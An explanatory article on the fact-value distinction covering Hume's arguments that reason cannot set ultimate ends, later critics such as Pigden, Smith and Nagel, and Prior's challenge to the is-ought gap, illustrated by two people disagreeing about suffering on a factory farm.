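# The fact-value distinction and whether terminal values can be objectively grounded

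## What is the dispute about?

The fact-value distinction is the line philosophers draw between descriptive claims, which concern how things are, and normative claims, which concern what is good or bad, or what someone ought or has reason to do, want or believe. "This shed holds thirty thousand hens" is a descriptive claim, and "nobody should keep hens like this" is a normative one. The hardest cases involve terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. Philosophers have argued since at least David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) about whether reality or reason could ever show that one person's terminal values are right and another's wrong.

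Suppose two people, Ruth and Paul, visit a factory farm. They agree on everything a vet, a physiologist or an accountant could tell them, such as how many hens share a cage, how many have broken bones and what the eggs cost. They also agree about what the hens feel. Ruth wants the suffering to stop, but Paul does not mind it. He gives it no weight at all, rather than judging that cheap eggs matter more. Has either of them made a mistake?

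The set-up excludes errors that evidence could correct, such as a belief that hens feel nothing. Paul may still have missed that the suffering is bad, which would be as much a fact about the shed as the broken bones are. Ruth may instead be mistaking her own distress for a feature of the shed. Paul may have reasoned badly. Or they may simply differ, as people differ over coriander, though with much more at stake.

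When we say Ruth and Paul "agree on every fact", we mean every *descriptive* fact. McGinn argues in *Fact and Value* that statements about value are also statements of fact, so the real contrast is between value facts and non-value facts. If McGinn is right, Ruth and Paul may still disagree about a fact. Whether there are any non-descriptive facts is a large part of what philosophers dispute.

### Three things called "values"

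The word "values" can mean Ruth's state of valuing, which is her concern for the hens. It can also mean the thing she values, which is their being free of pain, or a supposed fact, that their being free of pain is worth valuing. The dispute is about whether there is such a fact. Nobody doubts that states of valuing exist, since psychologists study them, or that these states have objects.

People can value things that lack worth and fail to value things that have it, as Langton (2007) illustrates in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. A miser values money for its own sake, although money is only useful. A child may love a tattered teddy bear that has no value. Penicillin had value for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do. Many quick arguments about values confuse valuing with worth. "People's values differ, so there are no true values" starts from what people value and ends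 with a claim about worth, so it needs an extra premise. The argument that "values are obviously real, because people have them" needs one too.

### Ends, means and value in itself

Ruth is going to a planning meeting because she wants to stop the farm adding two sheds. She wants to stop the sheds so that fewer hens will live in cages, and she wants that because hens suffer in cages. If someone asks why she wants hens not to suffer, she may have nothing to add. Hume gave a well-known chain of reasons like this, from exercise to health. The meeting has instrumental value for Ruth, which is the worth a thing has as a means to something else. The end of the suffering is a terminal value, something she wants for its own sake. Philosophers also call this a "final end" or "ultimate end".

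The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, sets the distinction out in a small model of decision-making. The decider gives each outcome O a utility U(O), a number for how much the decider wants it, and has beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action A. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

summed over all the outcomes. Say that a sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and that she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Giving penicillin scores 0.9, withholding it scores 0.3, and the decider gives it. Terminal values sit in U. The instrumental value of penicillin comes entirely from the probabilities, so if the decider came to believe that penicillin kills, its appeal would vanish while U stayed exactly as before. Many political quarrels are of this correctable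 sort: two people who both want less crime can disagree about whether banning guns would bring it.

Ruth and Paul differ in U, and evidence cannot change U in the model. This is an assumption of the model, which takes utilities as an input, so it doesn't show that real values work the same way. A philosopher who thinks that reason can correct terminal values will say that the model leaves something out. A terminal value can also be outweighed by other values. Yudkowsky would withhold the penicillin if saving the sister somehow sent the Earth into a black hole, but he would still have wanted her to live for her own sake.

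A different question, "What's good about that?", leads to a similar chain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good because it brings them pleasure. Pleasure is perhaps simply good in itself. The entry argues that if each thing derives its goodness from the next, the chain has to reach something whose goodness is not derived. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley disagreed, holding that all value is extrinsic, which means that nothing is good except through its relations to other things. This chain would end in a fact about pleasure, whereas Ruth's ends in a fact about Ruth.

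In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) argues that philosophers mix two contrasts when they oppose "intrinsic" to "instrumental" value, as they commonly do. One contrast is between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means. The other is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which comes from another source. Immanuel Kant's view of happiness shows that something can be valued as an end and still have only extrinsic goodness. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, yet Kant held that it is good only when a good will accompanies it. On this view, happiness is a terminal value for everyone, but its goodness is extrinsic.

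Langton accepts the separation but amends it. Instrumental value belongs on both sides, since penicillin was useful before anyone valued it as useful. People can also value something as neither an end nor a means. A man who treasures his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, for example, values it neither for itself nor for its effects.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a thing can be good for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan offered the example of the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), defend the same possibility using a dress of Princess Diana's. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that such objects cannot be good for their own sake at all. Even if Tucker is right about the objects, Korsgaard's conceptual point would still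 hold that how someone values a thing and where its goodness comes from are separate questions. So the fact that Ruth wants the suffering to stop for its own sake does not show that its stopping is good in itself.

### Four claims under one name

At least four claims are called the "fact-value distinction", and people often defend one of them with an argument for another. Dodd and Stern-Gillet (2010), in *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy*, attribute this confusion to long familiarity.

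The logical claim is that no "ought" statement follows from "is" statements alone. However many descriptive premises Ruth collects about the shed, "the farm ought to close" will not follow unless she adds a premise that already contains "ought" or a similar word.

The semantic claim is that value words do not mean the same as any descriptive words. Two drinkers might agree on every quality of a wine and disagree about whether it is good, which suggests that "good" means more than a list of qualities. On one common account, the extra meaning is the speaker's commendation. *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* (2005) objects that this confuses evaluating a thing with being moved by it, since people can evaluate dispassionately. Similarly, Paul might sincerely agree that the suffering on the farm is bad and still not care, in which case he and Ruth would make the same judgment but differ in what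 moves them.

The metaphysical claim is that values are not among the facts, meaning that no states of affairs in the world can be said to be values (Crisp, *Fact/value distinction*, 1998). The epistemic claim is that people cannot know values in the way they know facts. According to Pomona College's course notes *The Fact-Value Distinction* (2022), Hume and the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore agree that the senses do not reveal values. Hume traces values to human passions, whereas Moore believes in facts about value that are not natural facts. So someone can accept the epistemic claim and reject the metaphysical one. Accepting only the metaphysical claim is harder, because if there are no value facts, there is nothing of that kind to know.

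In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), the philosopher Charles Pigden distinguishes three theses about moral judgements, and much the same distinctions apply to value judgements in general. *Logical autonomy* is the thesis that moral conclusions do not follow by logic from non-moral premises. *Semantic autonomy* is the thesis that moral words have no non-moral equivalents. *Ontological autonomy* is the thesis that only distinctively moral properties could make moral judgements true. Ontological autonomy is easy to confuse with the metaphysical claim, but Moore accepted ontological autonomy and denied the metaphysical claim, because he thought that goodness is a special property and that good things really have it.

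Logical autonomy does not entail semantic autonomy. In *Naturalism*, Pigden points out that logic alone cannot derive a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises about *Erinaceus europaeus*, because the word "hedgehog" is missing from the premises, even though the two expressions mean the same. The conclusion follows if the definition is added as a premise, but logic cannot settle whether the definition is true. Logic likewise does not rule out that "good" and "pleasant" are synonyms.

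Semantic autonomy does not entail ontological autonomy either. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, but people learned through chemistry that they name the same substance. "Good" might likewise differ in meaning from every descriptive word and still name a property that descriptive words also name.

The reverse entailments hold under extra assumptions. Ontological autonomy entails semantic autonomy if moral talk is not badly confused, because words that stand for properties unlike any others will lack descriptive synonyms. Semantic autonomy entails logical autonomy if logic is "conservative", meaning roughly that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not in the premises. Pigden at first suggested that a failure of logical autonomy would therefore count in favour of naturalism, the view that facts about value are natural facts, but withdraws the suggestion in the abstract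 to *Logic and the autonomy of ethics*. Logical autonomy is just one instance of conservativeness, so refuting it would undermine the assumption behind the entailment rather than semantic autonomy itself. Pigden's later paper *Hume on Is and Ought* defines semantic autonomy more strongly, as the thesis that moral conclusions do not follow even with the aid of true definitions. Semantic autonomy in this sense directly entails logical autonomy.

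Pigden defends a qualified form of the logical thesis, which holds that ethical conclusions need ethical premises. Even if his proof succeeds, it doesn't settle whether there is a deep divide between facts and values. Conclusions about hedgehogs also need premises about hedgehogs, yet there is no deep divide between facts and hedgehogs. Maguire, in *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics*, goes further and argues that the logical thesis was never the important one. He thinks the important question is whether non-ethical facts fully ground ethical facts, that is, whether they are enough to make the ethical facts hold.

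### Objective, objectively grounded, supervenient

Something is objective if it is true or real regardless of what anyone thinks, feels or wants about it. Facts about minds can be objective in this sense. A hen's pain exists only because the hen feels it, but it is real even if a person doubts it.

Langton's test for objectivity comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love a thing because it is good or it is good because they love it. In Ruth's case, the badness of the suffering is subjective if the suffering is bad only because she and others mind it, and objective if it is bad whether or not they mind and they mind it because it is bad. Langton compares an umpire, who calls "Out!" after watching the ball and can be wrong, with a boss who fires someone by saying "Out!"

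Universal agreement would not make a value objective by this test. Even if Paul and everyone else came to agree, the badness could still consist only in their all minding. Some philosophers find the standard too strict, and Langton allows that many would count values laid down by a god as objective enough, since they would not depend on human wishes. Intrinsic value does not guarantee objectivity either, although Moore thought it did. If people give themselves value by valuing themselves, each person could have that value even if alone in the universe. The value would therefore be intrinsic, but it would still depend on an attitude.

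A terminal value is *objectively grounded* if its justification holds for every agent, whatever that agent already wants. Objectivity is a separate property, and a value might have either one without the other. Paul might grant that the suffering is objectively bad and still ask why he should care. A defender of Ruth would then have to show that the badness gives every agent a reason to care. But if merely being an agent commits Paul to caring, Ruth's value would be objectively grounded without requiring any special value facts.

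*Supervenience* is the principle that two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some descriptive way. If two farms are alike in every descriptive detail, including how much pain the animals feel, one cannot be bad and the other fine. Most philosophers accept this principle. It applies to terminal goods too. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value explains that an experience can be good in its own right and still be good because it is pleasant. But the principle doesn't settle the argument between Ruth and Paul, because Ruth can call both farms bad and Paul can call neither bad without violating it.

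### The main positions

Moral realism is the view that some value judgements are true independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* uses a weaker definition, which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, so even a subjectivist can count as a realist. The naturalists and non-naturalists discussed below are realists in the stronger sense. Humeanism about reasons and constitutivism mainly concern what agents have reason to do, so either can be combined with several of the other views.

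- Naturalists about value hold that facts about value are facts of the kind the sciences and ordinary observation study, so that investigation could in principle show the suffering to be bad.
- Non-naturalists hold that there are objective facts about value and that they are not natural facts, so that Paul may have missed something no vet could have found.
- Subjectivists, as Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, describes them, identify good ends by reference to some psychological state, such as desire or pleasure.
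- Expressivists hold that value judgements express attitudes or plans and do not primarily describe anything, so that in calling the farm terrible Ruth is opposing it more than reporting on it.
- Error theorists hold that people who make value judgements try to state objective facts, that there are no such facts, and that the judgements are therefore untrue, Ruth's included.
- Humeans about reasons hold that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person already wants or cares about, so that Paul has a reason to help the hens only if something he already cares about supplies one.
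- Constitutivists hold that being an agent at all commits one to certain norms or ends, and some of them would try to show that Paul's indifference conflicts with commitments he cannot give up.

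## What did Hume argue about reason and ultimate ends?

On Hume's view, Paul has made no mistake in his reasoning, because no reasoning could by itself have made him care about the hens. Most moral philosophers before Hume taught that people act well when reason governs their passions. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume tried to prove against them that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. "Passion" covers desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and grief. "Reason" is the ability to discover what is true or false.

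### Reason directs an impulse but does not supply it

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds, demonstrative and probable. Demonstrative reasoning traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics. Probable reasoning uses experience to work out how things in the world are related, especially by cause and effect. If neither kind can move the will, then reason alone cannot move it.

Hume expects few people to claim that demonstrative reasoning alone causes action. Such reasoning, as in mathematics, deals with ideas, while action takes place among real things. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only to learn what single sum will have the same effect, in paying a debt or going to market, as all the separate items together. The arithmetic affects what he does by helping him judge causes and effects.

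Hume explains how reasoning about causes changes what people do. When people expect pain or pleasure from something, they feel aversion or attraction towards it. The feeling then spreads to the thing's causes and effects, which reasoning identifies. Someone who dreads toothache comes to want a dental appointment, and would stop wanting it on learning that the dentist was a fraud. The dread of pain motivates them, and reasoning only directs that motive. If someone cares about neither a cause nor its effect, learning that they are connected will not motivate them. Suppose Ruth and Paul both learn that a new design of cage prevents broken bones. Ruth, who cares about preventing them, will want the farm to buy it, but Paul will gain no new desire because he doesn't mind whether the bones break.

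Hume then argues that reason cannot oppose a passion. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. If reason could supply that contrary impulse, it could also produce an action when nothing stood in the way, and he has just argued that it can't. So whatever restrains a passion must be another passion. This is the argument behind his best-known sentence, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

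According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume's argument from the two kinds of reasoning is largely empirical. It depends on how reasoning seems to work when people act, so a clear case of reasoning creating a new desire by itself would count against it.

### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume also has an argument that does not depend on observing what moves people. A belief is a kind of copy. It represents something, and it is false if the thing is not as represented. A passion, Hume claims, is an "original existence" and copies nothing. Being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. To be contrary to reason, something must be a copy that disagrees with its original. Since a passion is not a copy, it cannot be contrary to reason.

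An obvious objection is that anger is usually about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* replies on Hume's behalf that someone may be angry because a friend has betrayed them, but the anger is a response to the betrayal, not a representation of it. This reply works less well for desires. Ruth wants the hens to be free of pain, and it is hard to describe her desire without mentioning pain-free hens. Most philosophers now accept that desires represent something, including many who side with Hume. They need a different explanation of why a desire cannot be false, which the idea of "direction of fit", discussed below, is meant to provide.

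### The scratched finger

If passions cannot be false, people who call a passion unreasonable must be speaking loosely about a judgement that goes with it. Hume finds only two cases:

- The passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there.
- The person acts on the passion but chooses means that will not achieve the end, because of a mistake about causes and effects.

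Even then, the mistake is in the judgement, and the passion ends as soon as the person recognises it. Someone who longs for a fruit because they believe it is delicious stops longing for it when they learn that it tastes bad.

Hume applies this test in his most notorious example. A person could, he writes, "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. Someone with this preference may know what a scratch is like, know what the end of the world would involve, and make no mistake about how to avoid the scratch. That person makes neither kind of error, so the preference is not contrary to reason. The same holds for wild generosity, as when a man chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, and for imprudence, as when someone knowingly prefers his own lesser good to his greater. Paul also passes the test, since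 in the story he knows every descriptive fact and is not confused about means.

None of this makes the preference acceptable. In the first appendix to *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume contrasts Oedipus, who killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, with the emperor Nero, who killed his mother, Agrippina, knowing all the circumstances. People detest Nero because they feel sentiments he had hardened himself against, not because they have noticed some relation he missed. Hume would let Ruth condemn Paul in the same way, but he would deny that she was pointing out an error of reasoning.

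### Calm passions

Many people will object that they have experienced reason restraining a passion. For example, a woman wants a third slice of cake, thinks of her health and puts the plate down. It feels to her as if a thought, rather than another craving, stopped her.

Hume answers that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Reasoning usually produces no noticeable emotion, and neither do certain settled desires, so people who judge by how things feel assume that both come from the same faculty. Some calm passions are instincts, such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children. Another is the general appetite for good and aversion to evil. The woman's concern for her health is a desire of this kind. Hume says that what people call strength of mind is the habit of letting calm passions prevail over violent ones, though nobody manages it every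 time.

The explanation is plausible, and unlike a simpler theory, it accounts for the fact that people often act against both their strongest feeling and their greatest interest. But it makes Hume's thesis harder to test because, by his own account, people know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel. Whenever someone appears to act on reason alone, a follower of Hume can say that an unnoticed desire motivated the action. The critic then needs a case in which no such desire could have existed beforehand.

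### Where reasons for wanting run out

Ruth's chain of reasons, which ended with the hens' suffering, follows a pattern from the same appendix to the *Enquiry*. Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs his health to work, that he works for money, and that money is a means to pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. One thing cannot be wanted for the sake of another forever, so something must be desirable on its own account. Hume concludes that ultimate ends "recommend themselves entirely to the sentiments and affections of mankind" and do not depend on the intellect.

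Both chains end in the man's own pleasure or pain, but Hume did not think every chain must end there. In the next appendix he argues against the view that all desire is selfish. A hungry person wants food, and the pleasure of eating comes from satisfying that hunger. Similarly, someone can want another's happiness directly, and enjoy bringing it about because they wanted it. So Ruth's concern for the hens can be an ultimate end without being a disguised concern for herself.

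Hume makes two claims in this passage, and the regress supports only one of them well. It shows that people cannot go on forever justifying each end by a further end, but not that the last end has no rational support. Proofs in geometry also stop somewhere, and many people think that we recognise their starting points as true through reason, without deriving them from anything. A rationalist could hold that we recognise the badness of pain in a similar way. To rule this out, Hume needs his other claim, that only sentiment can recommend an end, which depends on his arguments about what reason can do.

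### From motivation to morals

In Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, uses his conclusion about motives to argue about morality. Philosophers call this the motivation argument, and it runs as follows:

1. Moral judgements influence people's passions and actions.
2. Reason alone cannot influence passions or actions.
3. Therefore moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

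Hume supports the first premise by appealing to ordinary life. Moralists would be wasting their time with rules and precepts if morality had no influence on conduct, and people often do things because they think they are a duty, or avoid things because they think they are unjust. The second premise comes from Book 2.

Hume argues that acting on a false belief is not what makes an action wrong. He imagines a man who mistakes a nasty fruit for a delicious one and then goes the wrong way about reaching it. The man has made two errors, but nobody thinks him wicked. A mistake about right and wrong cannot create the difference between them either, because there must already be a real difference for the person to be mistaken about.

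In *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, Charles Pigden attacks both premises of Hume's argument. He compares moral teaching with the health warning on a cigarette packet. Both would be pointless if they influenced no one, but the belief that smoking kills deters people only because they already want to live. Moral beliefs may work in the same way, through a general desire to do the right thing that parents take trouble to instil. Hume needs the stronger premise that moral judgements move people *by themselves* to reach his conclusion, and Pigden finds no argument for it in Hume's text.

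The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that explaining moral action by this general desire misrepresents good people. A good husband saves his wife because she is his wife, and it would be one thought too many to add that husbands ought to save their wives. Pigden answers with two letters that a member of Amnesty International might write. The member gladly writes one for a jailed philosopher whose politics he shares, but writes the other, for a prisoner whose beliefs revolt him, only because he thinks he should. The second case is surely familiar, and if it is common, Hume's evidence that duty influences people doesn't show that moral judgements can influence them without help from a desire.

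The inference from the premises to the conclusion is also open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it seems to need the principle that if A alone cannot produce X, and B does produce X, then A alone cannot produce B. Hume says something close to this, that an active principle can never be founded on an inactive one, but does not defend it.

### Can a belief create a desire?

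Pigden's objection to the second premise bears more directly on terminal values. Many followers of Hume hold that every action needs a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. This is weaker than what Hume requires. If a belief produced a desire without help from any earlier desire, and the new desire led to an action, the action would still need a desire, but reason would have started the process. So Hume must also hold that a belief cannot create a new desire, except a desire for the means to something the person already wants.

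Pigden thinks Hume reaches this stronger claim by a faulty inference. A belief about causes and effects will not move someone who is indifferent to them, but it does not follow that anyone who is moved already had a desire. A man watching television might want a beer when he learns that there is some in the fridge. He need not have wanted one already, but he must have been the sort of person who would want one on learning this. Pigden calls this a disposition to acquire desires, and argues that it is not itself a desire because it has no definite object. Someone who likes chocolate tends to want some when it is there, but doesn't aim for a certain amount a day.

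Pigden's other examples concern the kind of reasoning that Hume thought least able to move anyone. Bertrand Russell began Euclid at eleven and later compared the experience to first love. Thomas Hobbes, at forty, came across the proof of Pythagoras's theorem, refused to believe it, traced it back step by step and fell in love with geometry. Each then wanted to do things he had not wanted to do before, and not as a means to some earlier goal. Pigden also takes up an argument from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid about the desire for one's own long-term good, the calm passion that followers of Hume most often rely on. Nobody can have this desire without first believing that they are a being who lasts through time and can fare well or badly. Babies do not have this belief, so they cannot be born with the desire, and hardly anyone wants to fare well as a means to something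 else. People therefore seem to acquire the desire because they acquire the belief.

Reid's case is the hardest for Hume because it uses Hume's own explanation of self-control against him. A defender could reply that some vaguer desire was there all along, but that assumes the thesis it is meant to save. Still, these examples do more damage to Hume's account of motivation than to his view of ultimate ends. Pigden accepts that Russell and Hobbes must have had an unusual disposition, since most people can read Euclid without coming to love geometry. He also suggests that Hume's thesis might survive if it said that no belief gives rise to a new desire without the help of an earlier desire or a disposition to acquire one. This amended thesis fits Ruth and Paul, whose shared beliefs about the hens produce a desire in Ruth but not in Paul because their dispositions differ. A rationalist has to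 show that some dispositions are part of being rational, so that anyone who lacks them is to that extent unreasonable. Reid seems to have thought this about the concern for one's own good, and Pigden leaves the question open.

Pigden also objects that the whole argument begs the question. Hume sorts the products of reason into relations of ideas and beliefs about causes, finds that neither kind moves people, and concludes that moral judgements are not among them. But he left moral judgements off the list from the start. Hume has separate arguments for leaving them out. A sapling that grows up and kills its parent oak stands in the same relations to it as a murderer does to a murdered parent, yet nobody blames the tree, so wickedness cannot consist in those relations. And someone who examines a wilful murder will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its vice.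 If these arguments succeed, they answer Pigden's objection, but they also establish on their own that morality does not come from reason, so the motivation argument is not needed.

Some philosophers of Hume's time held that eternal truths about right and wrong bind every rational mind. Hume replies that proving these truths exist would not be enough. A person can know what virtue is without conforming their will to it, so these philosophers must also prove that the truths would move every well-disposed mind, however much the minds differed in other ways. He thinks this is impossible, because people learn what causes what only from experience, and nobody has experience of all possible minds. A rationalist can answer that the claim concerned what a mind would want *in so far as it was rational*, not how all minds would in fact respond, and that a mind that stayed unmoved might be failing to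 be rational.

### Nagel, Smith and direction of fit

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave such an answer in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He granted that a desire lies behind every intentional action, but thought that some desires are "motivated", meaning that people arrive at them by deliberating. Nagel held that what motivates these desires need not be another desire. Suppose Paul believes that someone wants something and that he could help bring it about. On a principle of the kind Nagel defends, these beliefs alone rationally require Paul to want to help.

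Smith's influential defence of the opposing view began with *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It depends on a difference between beliefs and desires called direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world. If Ruth believes that there are six hens in a cage and counts five, she should change her belief. With a desire, the world is supposed to fit the state of mind. If she wants the cages empty and finds them full, she has a reason to empty them, but not to give up the desire. The distinction repairs Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. Ruth's desire does represent empty cages, but it is not mistaken when the cages are full.

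Smith (1988) uses the distinction to argue against Nagel in *Reason and Desire*. He argues that having a motive means having a goal, and a goal is something the world is supposed to fit. Beliefs, by contrast, are supposed to fit the world, so no belief can be a motive, whether for an action or for another desire.

Smith thinks this supports Hume only up to a point. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match will be off if it rains, will conclude that the match is off. The first two beliefs rationally explain the third, although nobody would call them a motive for it. Smith allows that beliefs might likewise explain a desire without being motives for it. If there were a norm like Nagel's, a rational person with the right beliefs would come to have the desire. He concludes that direction of fit is neutral on whether there are such norms. It therefore preserves Hume's literal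 claim that reason is not a motive, but leaves open whether reason could lead Paul to a new ultimate end.

Critics doubt that the argument establishes even this much. Smith's argument requires that no single state can be both a belief and a desire. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that the two directions of fit could attach to different contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. A single state could therefore aim to fit the world in one respect and to change it in another without contradiction. The only remaining objection to such states is that a theory without them is simpler. Philip Pettit, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), also thought that Smith's arguments did not settle the issue in Hume's favour.

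Other philosophers reject Hume's picture of desire itself. McCormack (2023) compares two recent proposals. On the first, which Alex Gregory defends, wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. On the second, a desire presents an action as good in some respect, much as sight presents a tomato as red. If either is right, a desire can misrepresent things, and Paul's lack of desire might mean he is missing something. But he would be mistaken only if there were reasons or goodness for him to miss, so we can't use either proposal to decide between him and Ruth without a theory of value.

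### What did Hume conclude about morality?

Many readers have taken the motivation argument to show that moral judgements are neither true nor false. They reason that beliefs cannot move people but moral judgements do, so moral judgements are not beliefs. This view is called non-cognitivism, and its main modern form is expressivism. Some also find non-cognitivism in Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" at the end of the same section.

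Pigden argues that Hume thought moral judgements could be true or false. Hume concluded that moral distinctions do not come from *reason*, but he also thought that some beliefs come straight from the senses, such as the belief that the book on the table is red. Just before the remark about "is" and "ought", Hume compares virtue and vice to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the science of his day placed in the perceiver's mind and not in objects. "This rose is red" can still be true or false on that view. On Pigden's reading, a rose is red if it tends to produce a certain sensation in people who see normally in normal light, and an action is right if it tends to produce approval in a spectator who is impartial and has no relevant false beliefs. Pigden adds that Hume took the idea from the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, and that readers understood Hume this way for about two hundred years.

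Hume's remarks on moral judgement support different readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four with serious support: that moral judgements state nothing and only express or consist in feelings, that they describe a spectator's feelings, that they ascribe to a thing the power to cause such feelings, and that Hume recognised both a moral feeling, which cannot be true, and a moral belief, which can. On balance, the passages favour the readings on which moral judgements can be true. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that to call an action vicious is to *mean* that one's nature produces a feeling of blame at the thought of it, which could be false. In the *Enquiry*, he defines virtue as whatever mental action or quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and calls it a plain matter of fact which ones do so.

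If Pigden is right about Hume, Paul makes a false judgement when he denies that cruelty to hens is a vice, provided that impartial, well-informed people would disapprove of it. If Paul accepted that it is a vice but remained unmoved, Hume would find no error in him. But the truth that cruelty to hens is a vice would not be objective in the strict sense, because it would depend on how human beings are made. Hume writes in the *Enquiry* that the standard of taste, unlike that of reason, comes from "the internal frame and constitution of animals".

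Scholars also disagree about how little Hume left for reason to do. In *Hume*, Millican warns against reading the line about the slave of the passions to mean that reason has no power over conduct. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume writes that beliefs influence the passions, and he regards the expectation of pleasure and pain as the chief cause of action. Millican thinks the famous argument is best read as a way of sorting mental faculties, separating the discovery of truth from intentional action. Hume left the argument out when he rewrote his moral theory as the *Enquiry*, the book by which he wished readers to judge him. There he gives reason a large share in moral decisions, since only reason can show which actions and traits are useful. He also calls people who deny the reality of moral distinctions disingenuous.

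Even so, interpreters disagree about whether Hume thought that reason requires people to take the means to their own ends. Smith uses two examples to show why the *Treatise* has difficulty with this requirement. In the first, a man who wants a gin and tonic drinks from a glass that, unknown to him, contains gin and petrol. Hume can trace this error to a false belief. In the second, a man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso he could buy, but has no desire to buy it. None of his beliefs is at fault, yet he still seems irrational. Smith concludes that reason does impose at least one requirement on desires that is not a requirement on beliefs. Hume could accept this requirement with little change to his view of ultimate ends, because it tells people what to want only given what they already want. It would not apply to Paul, who does not want the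 hens to be well.

Near the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume considers a "sensible knave" who generally follows the rules of honesty but breaks them whenever he would benefit. Hume offers him reasons to be honest, such as peace of mind and the risk of being caught, but admits that it will be difficult to find an answer that satisfies a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy.

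## Can an "ought" be deduced from an "is"?

Hume ends the section of the *Treatise* on morality and reason by complaining that other writers begin with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to sentences that all contain "ought" or "ought not". He says they should notice and explain the new relation that "ought" expresses. They should also give a reason for what "seems altogether inconceivable", that this relation can be deduced from others entirely different from it. He expected that readers who insisted on this would overturn all the common systems of morality.

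Ruth would fail this test if she inferred "the farm ought to close" directly from the facts about the cages. She could add the premise that farms causing this much suffering ought to close, but Paul can reject it without denying any fact about hens.

### From an afterthought to a law

Pigden thinks the is-ought paragraph, though it reads like an afterthought, completes Hume's argument that nobody can prove moral truths by demonstration. To be provable, they would have to be self-evident or follow logically from other self-evident truths. Hume believed he had already ruled out the first possibility, and he meant the paragraph to rule out the second. He had probably learned the principle behind it as a student. Colin Drummond, his logic professor at Edinburgh, taught that the conclusion of a valid syllogism only rearranges what the premises contain.

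On this reading, Hume was making a point about logical form. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by its form alone, because "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form, a true premise and a false conclusion. Both the argument about Fritz and the one about hedgehogs and *Erinaceus europaeus* need a definition as an extra premise to be formally valid. Hume did not object to definitions that link facts to morals, since he defined virtue in terms of the approval of spectators.

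Mid-twentieth-century philosophers made Hume's paragraph famous, and "no ought from an is" became known as Hume's Law. Some, notably R. M. Hare and P. H. Nowell-Smith, thought it marked a boundary between statements of fact and value judgements, which they took to be more like commands. Pigden blames logical positivism for this view. Positivists tended to think that a statement such as "there is a hedgehog in front of me" follows from statements about actual and possible sensations. If every kind of statement except the moral kind could be derived from observations, it was natural to conclude that moral judgements were not really statements. Without positivism this reasoning fails, because claims about hedgehogs do not follow logically from claims about sensations either.

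### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law in a book of 1949 and turned against it in an article of 1960, "The Autonomy of Ethics". His best-known argument against it uses only elementary logic. From any sentence A, one may infer "A or B", whatever B is. So this argument is valid:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

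A second argument is valid because anyone who knows that one of two alternatives is false may infer the other:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

If the "either … or" sentence is moral, the first argument has a non-moral premise and a moral conclusion. If it isn't, the second argument has two non-moral premises and a conclusion that is certainly moral. Either way, a moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises. The second argument's false premise about England doesn't matter, because Hume's Law concerns what premises entail, whether or not they are true. So if every sentence is either moral or non-moral, the simple version of the law, that non-moral premises never entail a moral conclusion, is false.

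Calling the mixed sentence neither moral nor non-moral avoids the problem, but it also exempts claims like "if Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" from Hume's Law, which was supposed to cover them. In standard logic, that claim is equivalent to "either Jane is not a citizen or she ought to vote", which is also mixed.

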